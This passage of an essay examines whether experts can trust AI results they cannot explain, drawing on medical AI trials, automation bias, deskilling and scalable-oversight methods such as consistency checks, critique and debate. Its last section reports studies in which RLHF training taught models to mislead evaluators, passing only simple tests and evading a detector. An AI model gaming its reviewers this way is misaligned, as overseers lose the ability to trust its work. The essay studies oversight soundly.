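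The AI group did at least about as well with 44% less reading for radiologists, so a clinic like those in the trial has good reason to adopt the system, even if no radiologist can explain why one mammogram scored higher than another. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that clinics could leave the reading to the AI.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

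Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how one language model plays five members of a medical panel. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another chooses the tests that best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the most likely one. The other two watch costs and check for mistakes.

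The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. The system started with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model had the full case file and released a finding only when the system asked for it. If the system ordered a test that was not in the file, this model made up a realistic result, so that a missing result would not reveal that the test was unhelpful. A third model graded the final diagnosis against the published one.

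*Science* published the latest results in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO got 83% of the cases right, while physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The comparison on the difficult cases is somewhat unfair to doctors. In the 2025 version of the study, all 21 physicians were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) also points out that the doctors were not specialists working together. Nori and colleagues ask whether an AI that knows every specialty should be compared with a single doctor or with a whole hospital team. A single doctor may be the right comparison for a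 patient in a remote clinic, but not for Steve Brown, who consulted several leading cancer centres.

None of the patients in the 304 cases was healthy, so the cases could not show how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who had none. An AI that suggested rare diseases too readily would not score any lower on these cases, but it could do a lot of harm in a general practice.

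The grader was an AI, so it might have favoured another AI's diagnoses. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from humans, and disagreed with the grader on only five. In four of these, they thought the grader had been too strict.

Many of MAI-DxO's diagnoses are also easier to accept than a risk score, because a doctor can confirm them. In one case, a man was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, and an ordinary language model attributed his symptoms to antibiotics and ordered an expensive brain scan. When MAI-DxO's panel asked about hand sanitiser, he admitted drinking it, and a blood test found raised acetone. His doctor could accept the diagnosis without knowing what led the AI to hand sanitiser. The same is true of a real patient in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026), for whom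 an OpenAI model correctly suggested lupus as the cause of heart inflammation.

This kind of check works only for diseases that the AI suggests. If the AI never mentions the right disease, perhaps nobody will order the test that would reveal it. Similarly, doctors usually take a biopsy when a mammogram looks suspicious, but a cancer that screening misses may take years to appear.

The simulations did not measure whether patients would recover faster or live longer. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test how well the tool can triage patients in emergency waiting rooms, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report. Researchers will compare the tool's assessments with those that physicians make independently.

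### How clinicians use advice they cannot explain

An accurate model helps patients only if doctors use it well. In a 2023 experiment, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues asked 180 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while the clinical history did. The predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when they were confident and reduced it when they were uncertain.

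Agarwal and colleagues identified two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray, and so counted some of the evidence twice. The researchers concluded that unless these mistakes could be corrected, it would usually be better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have them work together.

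Other studies have found doctors following AI too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some of the AI models the clinicians saw were deliberately biased. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. As an explanation, some clinicians also saw an X-ray with the areas that had influenced the model highlighted.

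| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations often highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the disease, which might have warned the clinicians that something was wrong. But the explanations reduced the damage by only about 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

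A biased model did much more harm than a standard model did good. Clinicians would do better without a model that behaved like the biased one in more than about a fifth of cases and like the standard one in the rest. With explanations, the break-even point would be about a third. These figures are rough because the clinicians were answering a survey and the researchers had designed the biases to be severe.

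Experience offers radiologists some protection against wrong AI advice. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had made up but presented as an AI's. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

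In studies with language models, doctors have both ignored good advice and followed bad advice. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual references. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must have ignored much good advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors whose AI advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%, while those with error-free advice scored about 85%.

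Doctors both ignore good advice and follow bad advice, as we would expect if they cannot tell which is which. Making them more sceptical would protect them from a faulty model, but they would also lose some of the benefit of a good one. Overriding the AI helps only if doctors do it mainly when the AI is wrong, so they need some way to recognise its mistakes, and an explanation is the obvious candidate.

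### Whether explanations help

In a survey that William Diprose and colleagues published in 2020, physicians compared versions of an imaginary AI risk calculator, and 88% preferred one that explained its output to one that did not. Physicians who understood the output better were also more willing to trust it. Only 170 of the 1,315 physicians the researchers contacted completed the survey, and they may have been those with the strongest views.

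An explanation that increases trust is useful only if the trust is deserved. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current methods of explaining medical AI offer false hope. Their example was a heat map, a coloured overlay that shows which parts of an X-ray influenced a model most. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia and the heat map highlights part of one lung. That area may contain both the cloudy patch that pneumonia causes and the edge of the heart, and the map does not show whether the model responded to one of these or to something that no human would look for. The doctor may assume it was the patch because that would make medical sense.

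An explanation could be worse than none, because a doctor who sees a reasonable-looking heat map may stop looking for errors. Clinicians in Jabbour's study did no worse with explanations than without them, but the results suggest that doctors cannot rely on heat maps to catch a biased model. Ghassemi and colleagues think that developers can still use explanations to look for patterns across many cases, but that doctors deciding about one patient should rely on thorough testing of the model instead.

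Their criticism applies mainly to explanations that a separate method produces after the fact. Some models, such as a short list of risk factors with points for each, are simple enough for people to read directly. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent how the model works. Caruana and colleagues chose a readable model for pneumonia because they could see and change the rule about asthma.

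Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretable models against the charge of lethal prejudice. They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. Suppose that doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. If they follow a black box that is right 95% of the time in a random half of cases, and use their own judgment in the rest, they will be right 87.5% of the time. If they instead follow an interpretable model that is right 90% of the time in nine cases out of ten, they will be right 89% of the time, so the less accurate model will help more patients.

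Hatherley and colleagues' argument depends on doctors' attitudes staying as they are. A hospital could also increase use of the black-box model by showing doctors the results of a trial like MASAI, or by building the model into the procedure, as MASAI did by using the AI's score to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. For many tasks, such as reading images, no existing readable model comes close to the accuracy of a neural network. The argument is strongest where the two kinds of model are nearly equal in accuracy and doctors have to decide whether to act on each prediction.

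Language models offer a different kind of explanation, written in ordinary medical English. Nori and colleagues read transcripts of MAI-DxO's panel and found that the panel often looked for evidence against its first idea, while the same model without the panel tended to stick to its first idea. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend this sort of use, which compares many cases to find out how a system tends to fail. But for a doctor with one patient, a fluent argument poses the same risk as the heat map, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. It may also be more persuasive than the heat map.

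### Whether a correct diagnosis gives a doctor knowledge

Schmidt and colleagues argue that a doctor cannot know a model's prediction is true just because testing has shown that the model is nearly always right. In their example, an opaque system correctly predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return, and the doctor has good evidence that the system is reliable. They say the doctor still does not know the risk, because the system could have malfunctioned without the doctor being able to notice. They think a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge, and the doctor's belief could easily have been false.

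The most natural objection is that doctors rely on many devices they cannot check. A doctor who reads a potassium level from a laboratory report does not know whether the analyser was working that morning, yet it would be strange to say that doctors never know their patients' potassium levels. One difference is that laboratories regularly test their analysers on samples with known values, so somebody would usually notice a fault. Doctors can also repeat a surprising blood test on a fresh sample, whereas running the same scan through the same model again will normally give the same answer, even if it is wrong.

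If this is the important difference, a hospital could give its doctors knowledge without making the model less opaque. It could test the model every week on patients whose diagnoses are certain and warn doctors when its accuracy dropped. These tests would be better at detecting a general fault, such as misreading images from a new scanner, than a rare kind of patient on whom the model has always failed.

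Schmidt and colleagues make the stakes part of their argument. A small chance of error may not matter if the prediction only affects the date of the next check-up. But if the prediction decides whether a woman has chemotherapy, the doctor has more reason to look for independent evidence, such as another test. The doctor can do this without deciding whether the prediction counted as knowledge.

### What happens to clinicians' skills

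All these ways of checking AI depend on doctors who can recognise the disease without it, a skill that regular use of AI may weaken. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. During a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen.

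After the centres introduced the AI, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors carried out both sets. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years of experience.

| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
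|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas was 6 percentage points lower than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a drop of about a fifth.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists* gives the figure for examinations with the AI on. The figure is surprising because it is lower than the doctors' rate before they had AI. The AI may have made up for only part of the skill they had lost. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors may have lost less skill than the study suggests, or none.

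The study cannot rule this out, because nobody randomly assigned patients to the periods before and after. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) suspects that the patients also differed in other ways. She also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for polyps. If they were busier and hurried in the later period, they would have found fewer polyps.

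The harm to patients is also uncertain. Advanced adenomas are more likely to become cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed after AI was introduced. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These cancer counts are small, though, and the overall drop in adenomas found is still worrying because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers.

Zhou describes one way AI might weaken a doctor's skill. An earlier study of colonoscopy videos found that doctors' eyes travelled less over the screen when the AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marker may search less thoroughly when there isn't one.

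If the effect is real, it also makes earlier trials harder to interpret. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Yuichi Mori, one of Budzyń's co-authors, suggests that some doctors in the groups without AI may have done worse than usual because they had got used to having it. In that case, part of AI's apparent benefit would come from a loss of skill that AI had caused. A trial can avoid this by including doctors who have never used the system.

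The study measured how well doctors find polyps without AI, which is not quite the same as how well they notice the AI's mistakes. A doctor who gets worse at searching might still recognise that the AI has marked a bubble instead of a polyp. However, the errors that matter most are the polyps the AI misses. To catch those, a doctor has to search as if the AI were not there, and that skill seems to have declined.

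A less skilled doctor is worse at checking an AI's diagnoses, but may also have more reason to rely on them. If a model is right 95% of the time and doctors' accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, a hospital that looks only at average accuracy will see less reason each year to let doctors override the model, and may not notice that this is partly because the doctors have become less skilled. It would then have fewer people who could detect a fault in the model or take over if it became unavailable.

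Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying explanations and "cognitive forcing techniques", which could include making doctors record their own opinion before they see the AI's. Doctors could also work without AI regularly, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. The Polish results give some reason to doubt that this would be enough, because in the months after the doctors started using AI, they still did almost half of the examinations in the study without it, and their detection rate fell anyway.

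## What specialists can check without following the reasoning

Premise 3 of the argument for specialist evaluation was that anyone who has the concepts can tell sound reasoning from unsound. A doctor who reads an AI's argument about one patient has to rely on this premise. Nobody needed it to accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026, because several programs checked the proof. Nobody needed it to accept AlphaFold's structures either, because experiments have shown how often they are right.

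Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested the premise fairly directly in *FindTheFlaws*. They collected long answers GPT-4 had written to medical exam questions, mostly to questions it had got wrong, and asked clinicians to judge them. The clinicians could look things up and typically spent 29 minutes on each question. On the 222 questions the researchers considered reliable, a single clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 56% of the flawed ones. The clinician's description of a flaw matched the reference description only about a third of the time. In the paper's 2026 version, descriptions by OpenAI's model o3 matched the reference for 80% of the flaws.

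The questions were unusually hard, and many of the clinicians practised in Britain but were judging answers to American exam questions. Warning them about the model did not help much. Before the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of such questions right. The one clinician who judged every question then agreed with the model less often (58%, down from 69%), but the others agreed with it as often as before.

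Programmers did much better with short programs, correctly judging whether a program worked 98% of the time. They had to back each verdict with test cases, such as an input on which the program failed. They found it harder to say what was wrong with an AI's written argument about a program. Their descriptions matched the reference 60% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, and 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict for a bad reason. People who understand the concepts can therefore be excellent at testing a result but poor at finding the fault in the reasoning behind it. If they can't follow the reasoning at all, they may still be able to test the answer in some other way.

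### Ruling out wrong answers

A specialist may know that an answer is wrong without knowing which answer is right. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such exclusions, even if nobody knows the right answer to any of the questions.

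Suppose each question has *K* options, only one of which is right, and a specialist excludes one of the *K* − 1 wrong options at random. Let *A* be the AI's accuracy. When the AI is right, it never picks the excluded option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the excluded one is 1/(*K* − 1). So the rate *r* at which the AI picks the excluded option is

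*r* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1)

and therefore

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*r*

If there are four options and the AI picks the excluded one 5% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. Yin and colleagues give an equivalent formula based on how often the AI avoids the excluded option.

The formula works only if the specialists do not choose which option to exclude. Yin and colleagues therefore propose picking an option at random for each question and asking the specialist responsible for that option whether it is the answer. The specialist then either excludes the option or confirms that it is the right answer.

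If specialists chose which option to exclude, the estimate could be badly wrong. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time and otherwise always picks the most tempting wrong option. If specialists always excluded the least plausible option, they would never catch an error, and the formula would put the AI's accuracy at 100%. If they always excluded the most tempting wrong option, they would catch every error, and the formula would give 55%.

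The formula also assumes that specialists never rule out the right answer. If they did so 5% of the time, whether or not the AI had answered correctly, the same AI would appear to be right only 73% of the time. This is a serious problem when the AI is better than the specialists, because its estimated accuracy falls whenever it picks a right answer that they have rejected.

An exclusion also provides less information than a right answer. With *K* options and an accuracy of *A*, a tester needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* exclusions to replace each right answer and keep the estimate equally precise. That is about 3.4 exclusions with four options and an accuracy of 85%, but 71 with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

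Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. They used 300 exclusions to estimate how well a small OpenAI model did on four-option medical exam questions. The estimates averaged 92.7%, the same as the model's accuracy on the full set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. On questions with ten options, the estimates averaged 77%, compared with an accuracy of 78%, but the standard deviation was about 8 points. The method worked worst on a small set of Japanese financial reports, which the AI had to sort into 16 industries. Exclusions gave an accuracy of 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19%. Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents, and the resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three sets of questions.

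However, no specialists took part. The researchers generated the exclusions from the known answers, so they tested the statistics but not whether cardiologists can reliably rule out heart disease. Real specialties also overlap. Steve Brown's disease, AL amyloidosis, starts in the bone marrow and often damages the heart, so a cardiologist could reasonably answer yes or no.

Even with specialists who make no mistakes, the method measures accuracy over a set of questions and does not show whether the AI is right about a particular patient. It also needs a list of options that includes the right answer. If an AI proposes an explanation that no field has considered, nobody will have put it on the list.

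### Answers that cannot all be right

Another way to catch mistakes is to ask an AI related questions and look for contradictions. If it gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Even someone who can't forecast football can see that a lower figure would be a mistake. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used this idea to test AI systems on questions whose answers people could not easily grade.

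One of these systems was Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human. Its evaluation of a position runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the evaluation should stay the same. When the researchers did this, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in about 1 in 1,100 positions.

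They also compared Leela's evaluations before and after the move it recommended. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, the estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate. A beginner could see that at least one of these estimates was badly wrong. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, such failures became only three to seven times less common.

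The researchers also asked two OpenAI language models for forecasts. The table shows how often the models' answers strongly violated three rules and what happened when the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and will not happen add up to 100% | 53% | 11% | 3% |
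| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| The chances of two events fit with the chance of each given the other (Bayes' rule) | 69% | 59% | 69% |

Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The last column is still a useful warning that training a model to pass a known set of consistency tests might not make it more consistent in general. GPT-4 became more consistent on the rule that the instructions targeted but not on the others.

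In a third experiment, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse. A lawyer could object to these decisions without knowing which defendants deserved bail.

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. It also doesn't show that the system is bad overall, since Leela beats every human despite its contradictions. Consistent answers can still all be wrong. For example, a chess program that called every position a draw would pass all of the chess tests. Fluri and colleagues accept that passing simple checks would not make a future model trustworthy.

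Specialists can add rules from their field, but these are less certain than rules of logic. For example, a doctor might require that a pneumonia patient with asthma never get a lower risk score than an otherwise identical patient without it. This rule would have flagged the pneumonia network that Rich Caruana and colleagues studied, without anyone looking inside it. But that network's predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual care, so doctors could have concluded from the violation only that something needed investigating. If an AI relies on an idea that a field lacks, its correct answers may also break some of the field's rules.

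### Critique and debate

A flaw in a long argument may be hard to find but easy to confirm once someone else has pointed it out. In critique, an AI therefore lists possible flaws in an answer and a person checks them. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which people who saw an AI's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than they did without help.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend different answers and a human judge picks the winner. A judge who could not follow a hundred-step calculation might still be able to settle a dispute about step 40. The method assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, giving an honest debater the advantage.

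That assumption may fail when the reasoning is hard to put into words. Recchia and colleagues imagine asking an AI which word is most likely to come next in a document. The AI may reach the right answer using thousands of faint statistical patterns that it cannot describe. If it could give a neater argument for a different word, debate would reward it for choosing that one. A dishonest debater might also produce an argument so long and complicated that its opponent could not find the faulty step, even knowing the conclusion was false.

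Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when a critic helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger one's answers. The stronger model answered programming problems or logic puzzles, the critic said whether it agreed, and the weaker model judged the answer. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the weaker model's judgments, which accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as without the critic. A single critique helped about as much as a full debate with rebuttals.

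In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to report the critic's disagreement without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and all the judges were AI models, but human judges probably also need to check what a critic says. If the critic supplies an input on which a program fails, the judge can run the program on it, but a critic who only calls the program unreliable is asking the judge to defer.

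Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with human judges who were not experts. Each judge chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, whether right or wrong, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

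This is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and the group that saw debates initially did worse than chance. Abandoning their first opinions and guessing would have raised those judges' accuracy by 9 points. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised final accuracy to 65%. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing.

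### Whether help lets specialists judge work above their level

Most experiments of this kind use lay raters, so there is little direct evidence about specialists. *FindTheFlaws* provides material for experiments with specialists. It contains flawed long answers about medicine, science, law and programming, and experts have recorded what is wrong with many of them. Researchers can use these records to test whether a critic led the judge to the real flaw or only to the right verdict.

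The raters in *Confirmation bias* could have done as well by accepting everything GPT-4 said. The 106 raters, most without relevant training, judged its answers to questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They knew that the AI was usually right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The research made them more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. Their final judgments were right about 74% of the time, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

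Half of the participants also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but they did no better than the others. Experts reviewed the lists for the answers GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the questions would have helped a lay person find the truth. According to the paper, specialists might be less prone to this bias because evaluation is easier for them.

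Specialists can behave like lay raters when a question falls just outside their expertise. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Three of the AI's criticisms of one paper were counted as correct, although the rater admitted lacking expertise in the analysis procedure and wrote only that each critique "seems reasonable". The rater was deferring to the AI and could just as easily have accepted a plausible criticism that was wrong.

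AI assistance may also help people least when the AI is wrong, which is when they most need help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that one kind of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5 points, which could be due to chance. People seem to have benefited mainly from the AI's knowledge, without getting much better at noticing its mistakes.

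Even experts who notice a mistake may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI's assessments, some of which contained planted errors. They agreed less with the planted errors than with the correct assessments, yet they revised their own ratings after 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct assessments.

There is better evidence that specialists catch problems that AI critics miss. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) found that AI and human reviewers of data analyses caught largely different problems. The AI reviewers were good at finding technical errors and invalid methods that people had overlooked, but worse at judging what the results meant in the field. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a set of experiments run by a team of AI agents. The human supervisor caught between 12%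 and 26% of the errors made by the agents working under the lead agent, often by using scientific judgment or looking at charts of the results. These rates are modest, but a specialist doesn't need to read the agents' reasoning to catch an error that shows up in a chart.

### What approval and rejection are worth

How much a specialist's verdict should change someone's mind depends on how often the specialist would give the same verdict when it is wrong. Suppose someone thinks an AI's answer is equally likely to be right or flawed. If a clinician as accurate as those in Recchia and colleagues' medical test approves it, the chance that it is right rises only to about 62%, because these clinicians also approved more than half of the flawed answers. A rejection is much more informative. It raises the chance that the answer is flawed to about 85%, because the clinicians seldom rejected correct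 answers.

But rejection alone may not be enough to refute a very reliable AI's answer. If the AI was right 95% of the time, and the clinicians' error rates stayed the same, an answer they rejected would still be about 78% likely to be right. A fault that others can confirm can refute the answer, however good the AI's record is and even if nobody understands the rest of its argument. Examples are an input on which the program fails, two forecasts that cannot both be true, or a test result that rules the disease out. A mistake in one step of the argument is less decisive, because the conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

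Supporting an answer is harder, because a check provides much support only if a wrong answer would probably have failed it. If a wrong forecast would break a consistency rule one time in ten, passing that check raises an even chance of being right to only 53%. Specialists can provide much stronger support by ruling out every option except the AI's. With four options and three exclusions, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct, there is an 86% chance that all three are correct and the AI's answer is right. This works only if the list of options is complete.

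The programmers' approval was much stronger evidence than the clinicians'. The programmers accepted 99% of the programs that worked and only 2% of those that did not, so their approval would raise the probability that a program works from 50% to about 98%. A formal proof checker is even more reliable because it accepts no invalid step unless it has a bug. Approval can be strong evidence in these cases because the checks would catch nearly every error of the relevant kind, which a specialist's general impression of an argument can't be relied on to do.

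A hospital or laboratory could find out how reliable its specialists' approval is by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Writing convincing errors takes expertise. For the science questions in *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues recruited 20 specialists, 17 with doctorates, to turn AI drafts into flawed solutions that could fool a non-expert with internet access. Using errors the AI made on its own would be more realistic, but experts often disagree about what counts as an error. When two doctors reviewed 2,383 sentences from AI-written arguments about surgery, at least one objected to 1,077, but both objected to only 598.

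Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may differ from the errors an AI makes when trying to deceive people. Specialists also cannot plant errors that depend on ideas they do not have, so a high score on planted errors would not show how often they catch errors that depend on such ideas.

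## Advice and actions whose results come late or only once

Planting errors works only where somebody knows the right answer. If a government asks an AI how to reform its pensions over the next 40 years, nobody knows the right answer. Most of the officials who approve the plan will have retired before anyone can tell whether it worked. The mathematicians, biologists and doctors who accepted results they could not explain had evidence this government would not have.

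### What made acceptance reasonable

In those three fields, people could say exactly what would count as a mistake, because the claim was precise or the result was measurable. They usually had many comparable cases to learn from, and checks that came soon enough to be useful. The fields were stable, so accuracy one year helped predict accuracy the next. Nobody had rewarded the systems for convincing their reviewers.

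The table compares these cases with the pension plan, AI-written research on AI safety, and a single irreversible action, the release of mosquitoes carrying a genetic change that spreads itself through the wild population and is meant to stop them transmitting malaria.

| | Exact claim or measurable result | Comparable cases | Time until a check | Stable domain | Not rewarded for convincing the reviewer |
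|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, one short formal statement | Not needed, because programs checked this proof | A day | Yes | Matters little, because argument can't sway a proof checker |
| AlphaFold's structures | Yes, the positions of atoms | About 170,000 measured structures by 2020 | Often months | Yes, for ordinary single proteins | Yes, it learned from measured structures |
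| AI in breast screening | Yes, cancers found and missed | 105,934 women in one trial | About two years | Mostly, but scanners and patients change | Yes, it gives a score and marks areas without arguing for them |
| 40-year pension plan | Partly, because people disagree about the goals | A few | Decades | No | Often fails, because people's ratings help train language models |
| AI-written safety research | For today's models, but not for future ones | Many experiments, but none on future models | Days for some questions, years for others | No, each new model may behave differently | Often fails, for the same reason |
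| Mosquito release | Partly, because side effects are hard to list in advance | Almost none | Only after the release | Unknown | Depends on the system |

Strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another. One proof was enough for the Lean community because programs could check every step of it. The breast screening trial took years, but doctors could learn a lot from it because it was so large. The last three cases are weak on several conditions.

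The number of comparable cases limits what even a perfect record can show. If a system has been right in all of *n* independent cases, one can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 300 successes and no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. After only three successes, which may be all the evidence available for a pension reform, the limit is 63%. The calculation also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, which is hard to establish when those were pension reforms in other countries.

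AI-written safety research can be only partly tested. Researchers can quickly find out whether a new training method makes today's models less likely to lie, but they cannot test it on a much more capable model that nobody has built. This limit already matters because AI does much of the work at AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the results. When no experiment can settle whether the work is good, that approval is most of the evidence. In the TASTE study, however, specialists' preferences between safety proposals initially matched little more often than chance.

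### How training on approval weakens an expert's verdict

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the training then favours answers with high predicted ratings. People tend to rate correct answers highly, but also wrong answers that seem correct, so the training can encourage both.

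A reviewer's approval is weaker evidence for an answer if someone has trained the AI to obtain that approval. Similarly, an exam result is weaker evidence of what a student knows if the student has practised on the examiner's own questions, even if the examiner marks as carefully as before.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of training on human feedback in two small, long-outdated language models. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. After the training, the model was hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved its answers more often. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and their overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

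Suppose an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and evaluators accept 80% of right answers both before and after such training. Their approval would raise the chance that the answer is right from 50% to 66% before the training, but only to 55% afterwards.

The second model wrote computer programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to judge. They could run their own tests on the programs, which had made programmers' approval so informative in Recchia and colleagues' study. But Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of about 34 available tests. After this training, evaluators accepted 18 percentage points more of the wrong programs. These programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. The evaluators were as skilled as before,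 but the training had made their usual checks less useful.

The researchers did not tell either model to deceive anyone. They also tested a detector that had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

Most of the evaluators who judged the passages described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and those who judged the programs were ten students of computing or electronics. A specialist in a demanding field with a week to spend would surely catch more errors. But the clinicians in Recchia and colleagues' study had more time and still accepted over half of the flawed answers from GPT-4, a model that OpenAI had trained partly on human ratings. That study did not compare GPT-4 with a version that lacked this training, so it cannot show how much the ratings contributed to this result.

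Training on specialists' ratings would remove some errors, because specialists notice things that lay raters miss. The remaining errors would tend to be ones that specialists overlook, so a second panel of specialists with the same background would do little to catch them.

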